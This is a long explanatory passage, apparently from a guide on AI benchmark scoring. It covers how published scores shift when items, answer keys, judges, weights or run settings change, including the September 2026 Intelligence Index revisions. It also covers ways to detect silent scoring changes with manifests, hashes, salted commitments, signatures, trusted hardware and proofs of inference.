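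Varying the weights tests only one of the owner's choices. StoreBench's top four kept their order under all three sets of weights, but the order changed when Raghuvanshi and colleagues extended the task to a full simulated year and ran the models with different agent software. Qwen3.8-Max rose from fourth to second, and Muse Spark 1.2, last in the shorter tasks, overtook GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

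## How a published score changes when the system has not

An owner who recalculates a ranking with different weights knows that the formula has changed, but readers of a published score usually see only the new number. That number depends on every part of the scoring specification, and each kind of change to the specification tends to change the scores of some systems and components but not others. Readers can use this pattern to help narrow down the cause.

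### Items, answer keys and answer extraction

Suppose the company decides that 20 of its 100 questions are too easy and deletes them. If A and B both answered all 20 correctly, A now has 60 right answers out of 80 and B has 35. Correctness falls from 0.80 to 0.75 for A and from 0.55 to 0.44 for B, and the gap between them grows from 0.25 to 0.31.

Harder items can lower scores much further. Terminal-Bench tests whether an AI agent can complete work by typing commands into a computer's terminal. On 1 September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a score of 91.4% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on version 2.1 of the test. Within days, Artificial Analysis moved to version 4.0, on which the same model scored 52.0%. Terminal-Bench made up 10% of the Intelligence Index before and after the switch, so the new version alone lowered the model's composite score by 3.9 points.

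Corrections to an answer key can raise some scores and lower others. If three entries in the company's key are wrong and A gave the true answer each time, A gains 0.03 on correctness when the company fixes them. A system that had matched one of the wrong entries loses 0.01. That system may have made the same mistake as the person who wrote the key, or its training data may have contained the key.

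Answer extraction is the step that finds the final answer in a longer response. For multiple-choice questions, Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes a procedure that looks for a line such as "Answer: C" and tries eight other patterns if there is none. It uses the last match, in case the model corrected itself. If the firm dropped the eight other patterns, models that always write the requested line would keep their scores, but a model that writes "the answer is C" in one response out of ten could lose up to ten points.

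### Failed runs and judges

Some runs end in an error instead of an answer, and the owner has to decide how to count them. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*, on a study by the research organisation Epoch AI, reports that OpenAI could run only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of software bugs to repair, when it evaluated its models o3 and o4-mini. A system that solved 334 of those 477 problems would score 70.0% if the owner left out the other 23 and 66.8% if they counted as failures.

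One composite can contain several such rules. Artificial Analysis retries a failed request up to 30 times, reviews the remaining failures by hand and withholds results distorted by persistent failures. But in AutomationBench-AA, its test of work in simulated business software, a task that ends in an error scores 0.

A new judge directly affects only the components that use it, but it can raise one system's scores on those components more than another's. Suppose the old judge marked 20 of A's answers wrong, but five of them were correct paraphrases. A judge that recognises them would raise A's correctness to 0.85. B's very short answers are harder to misread, so its score may not change.

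In August 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced the judges of three tests and, in the same release, the grader for 𝜏³-Banking, a test of customer-service agents. The old grader had misgraded some agents that ran into trouble and recovered. Because these changes were released together, the change in a model's total score doesn't show how much came from replacing the judges.

### Normalisation, weights and components

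If the company calculated brevity as 1 − words/300 instead of 1 − words/400, A's brevity score would fall from 0.50 to 0.33 and B's from 0.95 to 0.93, even though no answer had become longer. Artificial Analysis reserves the right to make a similar change to AA-Briefcase, its test of office work, as models improve. An AA-Briefcase rating of 1,700 now contributes 9 points to the Intelligence Index. If Artificial Analysis divided by 2,500 instead of 2,000, the same rating would contribute 7.2.

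New weights or a new aggregation rule change only the composite score. The old and new rankings can be similar overall even when the top systems are completely different. Gilda and Gilda (2026), in *Position*, ranked 54 models from HELM Lite, a Stanford leaderboard with ten tests, first by their mean score and then by their lowest score. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.89, but no model was in the top five of both.

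When an owner adds or removes a component, other weights usually have to change because the total must stay at 100%. Version 5.0 of the Intelligence Index, in October 2026, removed four tests and added three. It also halved the weight of GDP.pdf, a test of questions about long documents, and changed the weights of the four categories from 30%, 20%, 30% and 20% to 25% each. A reader without the component scores can't tell which of these changes caused the difference between a model's old and new totals.

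### Statistical refits

Some scores, such as Elo ratings, come from a statistical model that the owner fits to many results at once. Each system's rating depends on which systems it was compared with and how those systems performed, so new results can change the ratings of old systems that nobody has tested again.

The owner must also choose an anchor, a fixed point such as a rating of 1,000 for human experts. Moving only the anchor shifts every rating by the same amount. Artificial Analysis re-anchored GDPval-AA, another test of office work, in June 2026 and twice more in September. A 100-point shift in the AA-Briefcase rating used in the Intelligence Index would move a model's composite by 0.75.

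A new fitting method can change the gaps between models as well. In September, the firm started to fit both tests with a method called Crowd-BT, which allows for judges that sometimes prefer the worse submission. In its standard form, the method gives each judge a reliability η and assumes that

observed win rate = η × true win rate + (1 − η) × (1 − true win rate)

Suppose one model wins 74% of its comparisons with another. Taken at face value, those verdicts give it a lead of 182 Elo points. If the judge's reliability is 0.9, the true win rate is 80%, because 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, and the lead becomes 241 points. Correcting for judge error therefore increases the lead based on the same verdicts, but the order of the two models stays the same. Artificial Analysis likewise found that the refit of AA-Briefcase shifted ratings but largely preserved the ranking.

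Refitting a composite score can reorder models whose scores are close. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, put GPT-4 at 126.2 (with an interval of about 121 to 130) and Claude 3 Opus at 126.5 (about 122 to 129). Both models are fixed, but a few new results could easily reverse their order.

The table lists the most likely symptom of a change in each part of the scoring specification.

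| What changed | What a reader would notice |
|---|---|
| Test items | Most systems move in the same direction, but by different amounts |
| Answer key | Small gains and losses that trace back to the same few questions |
| Answer extraction | One model or model family jumps and the others stay put |
| Treatment of failed runs | Systems with many errors or timeouts move most |
| Judge | Components with open-ended answers move, while those scored by code do not |
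| Normalisation | The normalised score moves, but the raw result does not |
| Weights or aggregation rule | The composite moves, but no component does |
| Set of components | A test appears or disappears, and all composites jump on one date |
| Statistical refit | Ratings of old models move without new tests of those models |

These symptoms suggest possible causes but don't prove them. If one model's score jumps while the others stay the same, the owner may have changed the answer extraction, or the developer may have updated the model without changing its name.

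### Differences in how a test is run

The settings a system runs under are not part of the scoring specification, but they affect its outputs. A score can therefore change even when the model, the items and the scorers stay the same.

The Decoder reports that Epoch AI compared popular software libraries for running benchmarks and found that they used different prompts and temperatures. Temperature controls how random a model's choice of words is, and the defaults ranged from 0 to 1. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the same model scored between 74% and 80% depending on the configuration.

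Agent software, which gives a model its tools and passes messages between the model and its environment, made a larger difference. On SWE-bench Verified, switching it changed the score of OpenAI's GPT-5 by up to 11 percentage points and that of Kimi K2 Thinking by up to 15. In a composite that gives such a test a 15% weight, a 15-point change would move the total by 2.25 points.

The widest differences came from API providers, the companies that run models and answer requests over the internet. The open model GLM-4.6 scored about 80% on GPQA Diamond through some providers and less than 40% through others. Epoch AI attributed such differences to limits on the number of requests, empty or truncated responses, lower token limits than advertised, and settings that did not reach the model correctly. An owner who switches to a cheaper provider can therefore greatly lower a model's score without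 changing the scoring code.

Agent software also explains why OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had two different scores on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive environments. Willison (2026), in *GPT‑6 Astra*, noted that Astra scored 62.7% with the benchmark's default software and 99.9% with software that kept the model's reasoning between requests and compressed long conversations. Both scores can be correct, but a chart that replaced the first with the second without a label would show a 37-point gain for a model that had not changed.

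### The Intelligence Index in September 2026

Artificial Analysis revised its Intelligence Index twice within days of Astra's release. On 1 September, the firm had given Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 66, the highest it had measured. Astra came out on 3 September, and Willison quoted the firm's first score for it as 61, the same as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and five points below Fable 5.1. On 4 September, Artificial Analysis introduced version 4.2, which put Astra four points ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol but still behind Fable 5.1. Under version 4.3, a few days later, Astra and Fable 5.1 both scored 53.

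| Model | 1–3 September, before version 4.2 | Version 4.3 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 66 | 53 | −13 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63 | 51 | −12 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 62 | 50 | −12 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61 | 47 | −14 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 61 | 53 | −8 |

All five models lost points because the new tests were harder, but Astra lost the fewest, partly because some of the tests suited it. In version 4.2, it passed every criterion on 33.2% of attempts at GDP.pdf, compared with 26.2% for Fable 5.1. With the test weighted at 10%, that lead was worth 0.7 points. In version 4.3, Astra led Fable 5.1 by 7.1 percentage points on the new Terminal-Bench, again worth 0.7 points. But two Anthropic models finished ahead of OpenAI's on AA-Briefcase, which had the largest weight of the new tests, at 15%.

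Some readers thought the timing of the revision was unfortunate. They suspected that the firm had hurried it because the firm's index rated Astra no higher than Astra's predecessor, while other benchmarks and users' impressions suggested a clear advance. They thought a revision before the two launches would have looked better.

When Artificial Analysis announced version 4.2, it said that it had planned parts of version 5 for months and had held back updates during recent launches. It said it wanted an interim update immediately because the frontier was moving so fast. In the version 4.3 announcement, it added that each change was justified on its own merits.

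The record supports part of this defence. Artificial Analysis had published AA-Briefcase results for Fable 5.1 on 1 September, so it didn't invent the largest new component in response to Astra's score. But it chose the date of the revision after seeing that score, and its reasons for the tests don't explain the date. An owner can avoid this suspicion by committing to the date and contents of a revision before a launch. Failing that, it can publish new models' scores under both the old and the new version for a few weeks.

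### Announced changes and changes in the small print

Artificial Analysis announced each of the September revisions in a post. Other changes are recorded only in a version history, a code repository or a footnote, which someone reading a chart has little reason to check.

Version 4.3 contains both kinds of change. The announcement lists the new Terminal-Bench and the addition of AutomationBench-AA, and links to the full changelog. The changelog, at the end of a very long methodology page, also includes two changes to how tests are run that the announcement omits. Artificial Analysis says it improved how it passes oversized images to models in GDP.pdf, and the new Terminal-Bench uses agent software called mini-swe-agent, whereas version 2.1 used Terminus 2. A reader who compares a model's results on the two versions of Terminal-Bench is therefore comparing different agent software as well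 as different tasks.

GDP.pdf results did fall at about that time. On 4 September, the firm gave Astra 33.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol 28.2%. By 9 September, the figures were 31% and 27%, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026). The new image handling may be responsible, but each result is based on 500 attempts, so rerunning the models could also produce a shift of this size by chance. With GDP.pdf weighted at 10%, Astra's drop would take only about 0.2 points off its composite score.

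That article mentions neither Astra's original 61 nor its original result in a separate composite, the Coding Agent Index. According to OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks*, which summarises the firm's earlier analysis, Astra had 67 points on that index and Fable 5.1 had 70. By 9 September both had 62. The summary and the later article contain nearly the same sentence about prices, so Artificial Analysis probably rewrote its launch article, though it could have written a new one and reused the sentence. Only a dated copy of the original page would show which it did.

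Readers can also lose track of the index version when they copy a score. In an FAQ answer on its Astra page, Artificial Analysis gives the model 57 points at its highest effort setting without naming the index version. Anyone who quotes 57 next to the 53 from early September could mistake a revision of the index for an improvement in the model. Raschka guards against this in his gallery by storing the date of each data pull, and his update program checks the index version and exact model name before changing a score.

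A scoring change disclosed only in the small print is not silent if users of the score can find out from the owner's records what changed and when. It can still mislead people, but the owner could prevent most of that by publishing the scoring version and date next to every score.

A composite score can also change because another organisation changes how it grades a test. Artificial Analysis sends answers for CritPt, a test of research-level physics, to a grading server that belongs to the CritPt project. When the project made its grading more robust, Artificial Analysis regraded all models and raised its version number to 5.0.1. If the project had changed the server without telling anyone, Artificial Analysis could have published a silent scoring change without knowing it.

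### What it takes to call a change silent

To support an accusation of silent change, an observer needs copies of the score from two different days, for the same version of the system under the same run settings. The observer also needs reason to think that the scoring changed and not the outputs. The clearest proof is one stored set of outputs with two different scores. The observer also has to look for a notice of the change where the owner normally publishes one, preferably in archived copies, because an owner can add an entry to a changelog after the fact.

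The figures OpenAI published with Astra meet some of these conditions. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the launch post from 3 September. OpenAI had published the post shortly after 2 p.m., withdrawn it and published it again later that afternoon with different numbers. Some of the numbers had changed again by the next day.

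| Result | First copy | Later on 3 September | 4 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate, GPT-6 Astra | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| Hallucination rate, GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | 78% | 83% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |

Astra's score on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, stayed at 97.6% throughout, so for a while its lead over Fable 5.1 appeared twice as large as in the first copy. Other changes went against OpenAI's interest. On HealthBench Professional, a test of medical answers, Fable 5.1's score rose from 56.6% to 58.1% and Claude Opus 5's from 54.5% to 56.4%.

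OpenAI replied that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points with the exact version of the model, the agent software and the run, and that it had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimates. It said GPT-5.6 Sol's score on an internal version of ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test, had risen from 5.5% to 11.5% because the higher figure came from a different run setting, a reasoning level that customers could not buy. OpenAI was considering returning to the 5.5% figure.

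The archived copies therefore prove that OpenAI changed published results without drawing attention to it, but not that it changed the scoring specification. A new run, a different reasoning level or a corrected copying error could each explain a new number. Outsiders have little chance of finding out why the hallucination test's results changed. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Forlini that OpenAI's technical documentation for Astra didn't even include the number of test items.

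Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, was not surprised by the late updates, since the model version, run settings and grading often change until just before a launch. He wanted companies to report what had changed about the assessment whenever they revise a score. Such a note would have taken OpenAI a line or two, and readers could then have known whether it had rerun the test or changed the scorer.

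### A program that recorded failures as successes

Sometimes the owner doesn't know about the change either. Gilda and Gilda built a 3,700-line program to compare AI agents on machine-learning research tasks. One part, written in Python, ran the evaluation, and another, written in Go, determined whether each script had succeeded. A default value in the Python part hid the Go part's result, so the program recorded every script failure as a success.

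The effect on a composite can be large. Suppose 10 of system A's 20 wrong answers are really crashes. If the company's software records them as correct answers, A's correctness rises from 0.80 to 0.90 and its composite from 0.68 to 0.73. When an engineer repairs the fault, the composite falls back to 0.68, and anyone who doesn't know about the repair will think A has got worse.

Tests of the individual parts, tests of the whole program and inspection of its output did not reveal the fault. Gilda and Gilda found it only by examining the database records in detail. They describe a single program and don't say how many results the fault affected, so their account doesn't show how common such faults are. But it shows that a program can pass its tests and produce plausible output while counting every failure as a success. A simple precaution is to give the software a script that must fail and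 check that the final record shows a failure.

Gilda and Gilda also revised the format of their stored results 13 times in five weeks, usually because an analysis needed information they had not saved. Without a version number in each file, an analysis script can combine results that don't mean the same thing. If a field called "score" first holds the share of attempted tasks that an agent solved and later the share of all tasks, the script will plot both as one series, with no sign that the definition changed.

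They also had the opposite problem, in which a limit in the system under test looked like a fault in the evaluation program. Scores kept stopping at 90.5% of the best known result because the language model always chose the same embedding model, a component that turns text into numbers, and that choice limited how high it could score.

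## Version numbers and hashes for weights, data and scoring code

A version number next to a score helps only if readers know what a change in it means. Artificial Analysis regraded every model when its index went from 5.0 to 5.0.1, a change that many people would take for a minor fix. Version numbers would be more useful if readers could tell from them whether old and new results are still comparable.

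### What a version number promises

*Comparing Evaluation Results Over Time* explains the version numbers in Inspect Evals, a collection of tests for the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software. Each test has a version such as 3-A. The developers raise the number when a change makes results no longer comparable, such as a change to the scoring logic, data, prompt or time limit. They change the letter when only the interface is different, for example when they rename an option. A reader can therefore compare a result from 3-A with one from 3-B, but not with one from 4-B.

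In February 2026, MLE-Bench, which gives AI agents machine-learning competitions to solve, went from version 3-A to 4-B. Among other changes, the time limit for each task rose to six minutes. Inspect Evals uses invented scores to show how this affects comparisons. GPT-4o gets 0.909 under version 3 and GPT-5 gets 0.955 under version 4, but some of the 0.046 lead may come from the longer time limit. Rerunning GPT-4o under version 4 gives it 0.920 and reduces the lead to 0.035. Running GPT-5 under version 3 instead gives a lead of 0.031. Either comparison is fair, but each requires another run.

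The comparability number covers run settings as well as the scoring specification, but it changes only if someone notices that an edit affects results. A developer who wrongly thinks a bug fix is harmless will leave the number alone. A hash changes with every edit, so an owner who records both can look for edits that changed the hash but not the comparability number.

### Printing the settings next to the score

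BLEU scores a machine translation by comparing its word sequences with those in reference translations. The result depends on details such as how the program splits text into words. In 2018, Matt Post found that common settings could give results up to 1.8 points apart, and released a program called sacreBLEU that prints a short line of text, called a signature, with each score. The signature lists the treatment of capital letters, the number of reference translations, the smoothing method, the test set, the word-splitting method and the program version.

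The company could print its settings under the composite, for example "weights 0.50/0.30/0.20, word limit 400, 100 questions, version 3". Anyone comparing two such lines can see which setting differs, whereas comparing two hashes only reveals whether something differs. The text of 100 questions and the scorer's code are too long to print this way, so the company also needs hashes for them.

EleutherAI's lm-evaluation-harness, a widely used program for testing language models, uses both version numbers and hashes. It prints each task's version number beside the result. If the user saves the model's individual answers, it also hashes each question, prompt and expected answer, and combines these hashes into one for the task. Editing a question then changes the task's hash even if the maintainer forgets to raise the version number.

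### Building a manifest

A manifest lists everything that determines a score, with a hash for each entry. The company's manifest would cover the versions of all software libraries and the whole scoring specification, including the judge's prompt and settings and the rule for failed runs. An engineer can look for gaps by copying only the listed files to an empty computer and running the scorers there. If the scorers don't run, something is missing from the manifest.

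The company then has to write its settings in one fixed form. 0.3, 0.30 and 3e-1 are the same weight but have different hashes. A program that calculates 0.1 + 0.2 in floating-point arithmetic gets 0.30000000000000004, which has another hash again. The company can avoid this by always writing two decimals, sorting the settings by name, and using the same character encoding and line endings everywhere.

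*MathLedger* (2026) describes a system for keeping verifiable records of learning experiments. The system writes its settings with names in alphabetical order and no spaces, in the style of RFC 8785, a specification for putting JSON data in a standard form. Its checking program rejects a record if a required hash is missing or doesn't match the file.

Next, the company hashes each part with a standard function such as SHA-256, which returns 64 characters for a file of any length. It lists the parts' names and hashes, again in a fixed order, and hashes the list. It publishes the list and its hash with the score.

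Suppose an engineer then mistypes the weight for format, changing it from 0.30 to 0.20. The hashes in the table are invented and shortened to six characters.

| Part | Hash before | Hash after |
|---|---|---|
| Test items | 3f9a02 | 3f9a02 |
| Answer key | b0714e | b0714e |
| Scorer code | 58cd91 | 58cd91 |
| Judge name, prompt and settings | e26b70 | e26b70 |
| Normalisation | 94a1f5 | 94a1f5 |
| Weights | c4e83d | 19d2a6 |
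| Aggregation rule | 0d7f68 | 0d7f68 |
| Failed-run rule and library versions | 72be19 | 72be19 |
| Whole list | 7a5c24 | e06b93 |

Only the hashes of the weights and of the whole list change. The hash of the whole list shows that something changed, and the list itself shows that it was the weights. To find out which weight, the reader needs both weights files. System A's score falls from 0.68 to 0.62 and system B's from 0.75 to about 0.66, although neither system's answers changed. The new weights add up to only 0.90, so a program that checks their total before scoring would have caught this particular mistake.

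The same method works for the parameters of a model. At 16 bits per parameter, the file for a model with 8 billion parameters takes up about 16 gigabytes, but its hash is only 64 characters long. If the company uses an open model as its judge, it can put this hash in the manifest, and anyone can check a downloaded copy against it. Rounding the parameters to save memory changes the hash, which is useful because the rounded model may give different answers.

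Even identical parameters don't guarantee identical answers. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, points out that the results of floating-point inference vary with the low-level code, the number of requests processed together and the order of additions. If this variation changes one word of an answer, the change affects every word after it.

### Two manifests in use

*RealVuln* (Pellew and Raza, 2026) uses a manifest for its test of programs that search code for security flaws. The test contains 26 deliberately vulnerable Python projects, in which Pellew and Raza labelled 796 places by hand. Of these, 120 look dangerous but are safe. The manifest contains a hash of the answer key, a hash of the default prompt for language models, and a commit hash for each project, which identifies one exact state of its files in the version-control program Git. If someone edits a label, a project or the prompt, the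 manifest changes.

The scoring code and its settings are not on the list. RealVuln combines precision P, the share of a scanner's reports that are right, with recall R, the share of real flaws that it finds:

Fβ = (1 + β²) × P × R / (β² × P + R)

β acts as a weight, since a larger β makes recall count for more. With β = 3, which Pellew and Raza recommend, a scanner from Kolega.Dev leads Claude Sonnet 4.6 by 73.0 to 51.7, but with β = 1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 leads by 60.9 to 52.4. These scores imply that Kolega.Dev's scanner finds about 81% of the flaws but only about 39% of its reports are right, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 finds about 50% and about 78% of its reports are right. The ranking reverses when β is about 1.3, and the manifest would be the same whether β was above or below that value.

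Pellew and Raza disclose that they developed the Kolega.Dev scanner. They report results for several values of β and publish their scoring code, so a reader could find such a change in the code's history. For the manifest to show it too, they would have to add β and the scoring code's commit hash.

*JudgeArena* (Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that records much more about each run. The program has a judge compare the answers of two models, then saves the exact command, all settings including defaults, the commit hash of its own code, the versions of the libraries it uses directly, and hashes of the judge's prompts. Lushtaku and colleagues claim that this is enough to reconstruct any evaluation fully.

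JudgeArena's record doesn't capture every change. JudgeArena hashes the numbers of the selected questions but not their text, so if someone rewrites question 17, the hash stays the same. It lists its output files with their sizes, but changing a verdict from 0.3 to 0.2 doesn't change a file's size. The commit hash identifies the last version of the code saved in Git, so it doesn't reflect later uncommitted edits. The record also leaves out libraries that JudgeArena uses only through other libraries.

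Still, such a record allows checks that a score alone doesn't. One published example lists 30 comparisons, with 3 wins, 23 losses, 2 ties and 2 missing results, and a win rate of 0.143. That is 4 divided by 28, so the program must have counted each tie as half a win and ignored the missing results. If it had counted the missing results as losses, the rate would have been 0.133.

### Committing to secret weights and test items

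Publishing the weights also shows developers which component to optimize. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues propose keeping a benchmark's content private and its design public. The content includes the questions, the answer key and the aggregation rule. The design explains what the benchmark should measure and gives evidence that it does.

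Truong and colleagues draw partly on an economic model by Ederer, Holden and Meyer, in which an employer announces that it will choose at random between two sets of weights. A worker who doesn't know which set will apply has to spread effort over several tasks. Choosing at random can work better than any published weights if the worker dislikes risk and knows better than the employer which task is easier.

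Secret weights make silent scoring changes easier, because readers can't see whether the owner adjusted them after looking at the results. The owner can solve this with a commitment, which means publishing a hash of the weights before seeing the results and the weights themselves later. Readers then hash the published weights and check that the two hashes match.

A plain hash would not keep the company's weights secret. Three weights in steps of 0.01 that add up to 1 allow only 102 × 101 / 2 = 5,151 combinations. Anyone who knows the format of the file can hash all of them in less than a second and see which one matches. The company therefore needs a salt, a long random string that it puts in front of the weights before hashing:

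commitment = hash(salt followed by weights)

A salt of 32 random bytes gives 2²⁵⁶ possibilities for each combination of weights, far too many to try. To open the commitment, the company publishes both the salt and the weights. It can't substitute other weights then, because nobody knows how to find a second input with the same SHA-256 hash.

The company must also decide how long to keep a salt. If it chooses a new one every month, the commitment changes every month, and readers can't tell whether the weights have changed until the company opens the commitment. If it keeps the same secret salt, an unchanged commitment shows that the weights are unchanged. Once it has published the salt, it needs a new one. It should announce in advance which commitment belongs to which score and when it will open each one. Otherwise it could publish ten commitments to different weights and later open the one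 whose weights favour its preferred system.

Even a salted commitment can't keep weights secret if readers can calculate them from the scores. B has 0.95 on both format and brevity, so its composite is 0.95 minus 0.40 times the weight of correctness. That composite is 0.75, so correctness has a weight of 0.50, and A's composite of 0.68 then gives weights of 0.30 for format and 0.20 for brevity. Rounded scores make the calculation less exact, but a reader can compensate by using scores from more systems. An owner who wants secret weights must withhold some of the component scores, which also hides gaming.

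For test items, the owner should give each question and answer its own salt. The answer to a multiple-choice question has perhaps four possible values, so anyone can find it from an unsalted hash in four attempts. The owner can then combine the hashes in a Merkle tree by hashing them in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, until one hash is left. To reveal one item out of 1,000, the owner publishes that item, its salt and about ten hashes from the tree, and the other 999 stay secret. This suits a benchmark that retires some questions every year.

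South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* that a company could publish the hash of a private dataset to show that it tested successive models on the same questions. The hash hides the questions from readers, but a dataset owner who tests a model through its developer's servers has to send the developer every question. Truong and colleagues therefore recommend replacing hidden questions regularly. Each replacement changes the hash, and the owner has to announce the replacement as a scoring change.

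### What hashes miss and when they raise false alarms

A hash can change when no score has. RealVuln's answer key contains a written explanation for each label. If Pellew and Raza correct a spelling mistake in one of these explanations, the hash changes, just as it would if they relabelled a real flaw as a false one. Readers who are alerted to such corrections every week will soon ignore all hash changes.

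An owner can reduce false alarms by hashing only what affects the result. For example, JudgeArena ignores the order of the question numbers, so reshuffling them doesn't change the hash. But ignoring too much can easily hide real changes. If the hash ignores capitalization in the answer key but the scorer doesn't, a real change will go unnoticed. Ignoring spaces in Python code would be worse, because indentation determines what the program does. For code, it is safer to accept the false alarms and rerun the scorer on stored outputs to see whether any score changes.

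Scoring can also change while the published hash stays the same. The company could publish the hash of one scorer and run another, by mistake or on purpose. A scorer may also depend on a library that isn't in the manifest. Suppose the judge passes mathematical answers to a library that determines whether 1/2 equals 0.5, and a new version of the library accepts more ways of writing a number. The correctness score would rise even though every listed file is the same. The company can prevent this by hashing a container image, a file that packages the scorers with all the libraries they need.

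A company's own files cannot ensure that a judge running on another company's servers stays the same. The manifest can record the judge's name and prompt, but the provider may replace the model behind the name. Lushtaku and colleagues mention this risk of silent updates as a reason to use open models as judges. An observer has to rely on repeated tests of a closed judge's behaviour to detect changes.

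### Signatures, public logs and trusted hardware

Unlike sacreBLEU's printed line of settings, a digital signature is made with a private key. The owner computes it from the manifest, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that the key holder approved this exact manifest, but the owner can still sign a false score.

*Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) proposes giving the signing key to a service with no stake in the result. The service would sign a record of the run's code, settings, reported scores and hardware activity. It would never see the dataset, so a researcher could run the right code on an altered answer key and still get a valid signature. Publishing a hash of the dataset would make this harder.

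According to *Beyond Training* (2026), none of the evaluation services from Amazon, Google and OpenAI cryptographically signed its results, and OpenAI planned to close its service at the end of November 2026.

A signed manifest, like a changelog entry, can have a false date. A public transparency log prevents this. The log accepts new entries but no edits, and its latest hash depends on all earlier entries, so anyone who saved an old hash can detect a deletion. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) applies such a log to a funding agency that uses AI to assess applications. When the agency adopts its policy, it signs the hashes of the approved model, the assessment criteria, the prompt and the software, and puts them in the log, so any later change to the criteria is detectable.

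An owner can use trusted hardware to show that the listed code produced the score. The processor runs a program in an isolated area and uses a key that the computer's operator can't extract to sign a hash of what it loaded. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) presents a prototype for evaluations in which the model's developer and the auditor don't trust each other. The isolated area first creates an encryption key and proves that it is running the approved software. The developer then sends in the encrypted model, and the auditor sends the encrypted test data and scoring code. The hardware runs the test and signs a statement that links the hashes of the model, data and code to the result. The signed statement goes into a public log.

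The prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B with parameters rounded to 4 bits on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the $0.12 for the unrounded model on an ordinary graphics processor (GPU). Most of the difference came from the general-purpose processors, and the isolation itself only slightly more than doubled the cost. At 1.84 tokens a second, 100,000 tokens take about 15 hours. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, was 51.4%, compared with 58.9% on the GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expect the extra cost to fall to a factor of about five on GPUs with built-in isolation, but they haven't tested this.

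Readers still have to trust the manufacturer of the hardware, and attackers have broken such protections before. They also have to check what the signed statement covers. *Training Witnesses* (2026) describes a leaderboard that can certify the inputs and outputs of an evaluation but doesn't verify the scoring. Its owner could silently change the scorer, although others could recalculate the score from the certified outputs.

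### Proofs of evaluation

A cryptographic proof of inference removes the need to trust a chip manufacturer. The owner runs the model and produces a file showing that a model with a given hash or other commitment gave a particular output for a particular input. A reader can check the file with much less work than running the model, and some systems keep the parameters secret.

South and colleagues used such proofs in 2024 to tie benchmark results to a hash of a model's parameters. Their largest language model had only 250,000 parameters and needed a separate proof for every token. Later systems have handled much larger models. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) measured one of them, DeepProve, and *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured another, zkLLM. Solberg presents his own system, Sable, and gives figures for FlashProve, a competing system from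 Anthropic.

| System | Model | Parameters | What the time covers | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues | nanoGPT | 250,000 | 1 token | 2,781 s |
| DeepProve | GPT-2 Large | 774 million | 16 tokens | 526 s |
| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B | 7 billion | One inference | 388 s |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 32 billion | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 s |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick | 401 billion | 1,024 tokens | About 9 s, averaged over a batch |

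The times come from different hardware, and the proofs cover different things. Sable checks every token of an answer, while FlashProve by default checks only one token for each stretch of text. Unlike FlashProve, Sable doesn't hide the parameters. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 Sable proofs would reveal them completely, so he recommends Sable only for open models.

Proving an output with Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model, but is already affordable for a small test. A proof for 4,096 tokens costs 6.4 cents. If each of the company's 100 questions and its answer totaled 4,096 tokens, proving all the outputs of one system would cost $6.40 and take about 2.6 hours on one GPU. Each proof is about 135 megabytes, and a reader can check it in 19 seconds.

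The company could save more by proving only a sample of the outputs, an approach that South and colleagues suggest for models in use. It would first publish a commitment to all 100 outputs, and a reader would then choose 30 at random for it to prove. If 10 of the 100 were false, the sample would have about a 98% chance of containing at least one of them.

Most of these systems are also limited because they prove the output of a simplified model. Sable replaces floating-point numbers with integers so that every result is exact. The integer model's most likely next token matches the original's at only 86.3% of positions in a standard text. Even so, the integer versions of two newer Qwen models scored within 1.6 points of the originals on MMLU. But the proof applies to the integer version, so the owner has to publish that version's score.

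In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) tries to avoid the substitute by proving randomly chosen parts of the floating-point computation that the provider actually ran. With the default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation, or replace just under half of the tokens in an answer, and still pass. The check may be enough to catch a provider that secretly serves a cheaper model, but it isn't enough for a test in which only the final answer counts, since replacing a few tokens can make a wrong answer right. Reducing the limit to a tenth makes a proof take about 6.6 times as much work, and short replacements could still pass. Song's main test used a model with 0.6 billion parameters, and one proof took about 450 seconds.

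A proof that the model produced certain outputs doesn't show that the owner scored them correctly. South and colleagues explain that a proof can also cover the accuracy calculation, so that the outputs stay private. This is simple when the scorer only compares labels, but much harder when it has to run programs that the model wrote. If a language model is the judge, its verdicts also need proofs, which takes more computation. An owner who can publish the outputs and the scorer doesn't need to prove the scoring, because readers can run the scorer themselves.

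## Rescoring stored outputs and recomputing the composite

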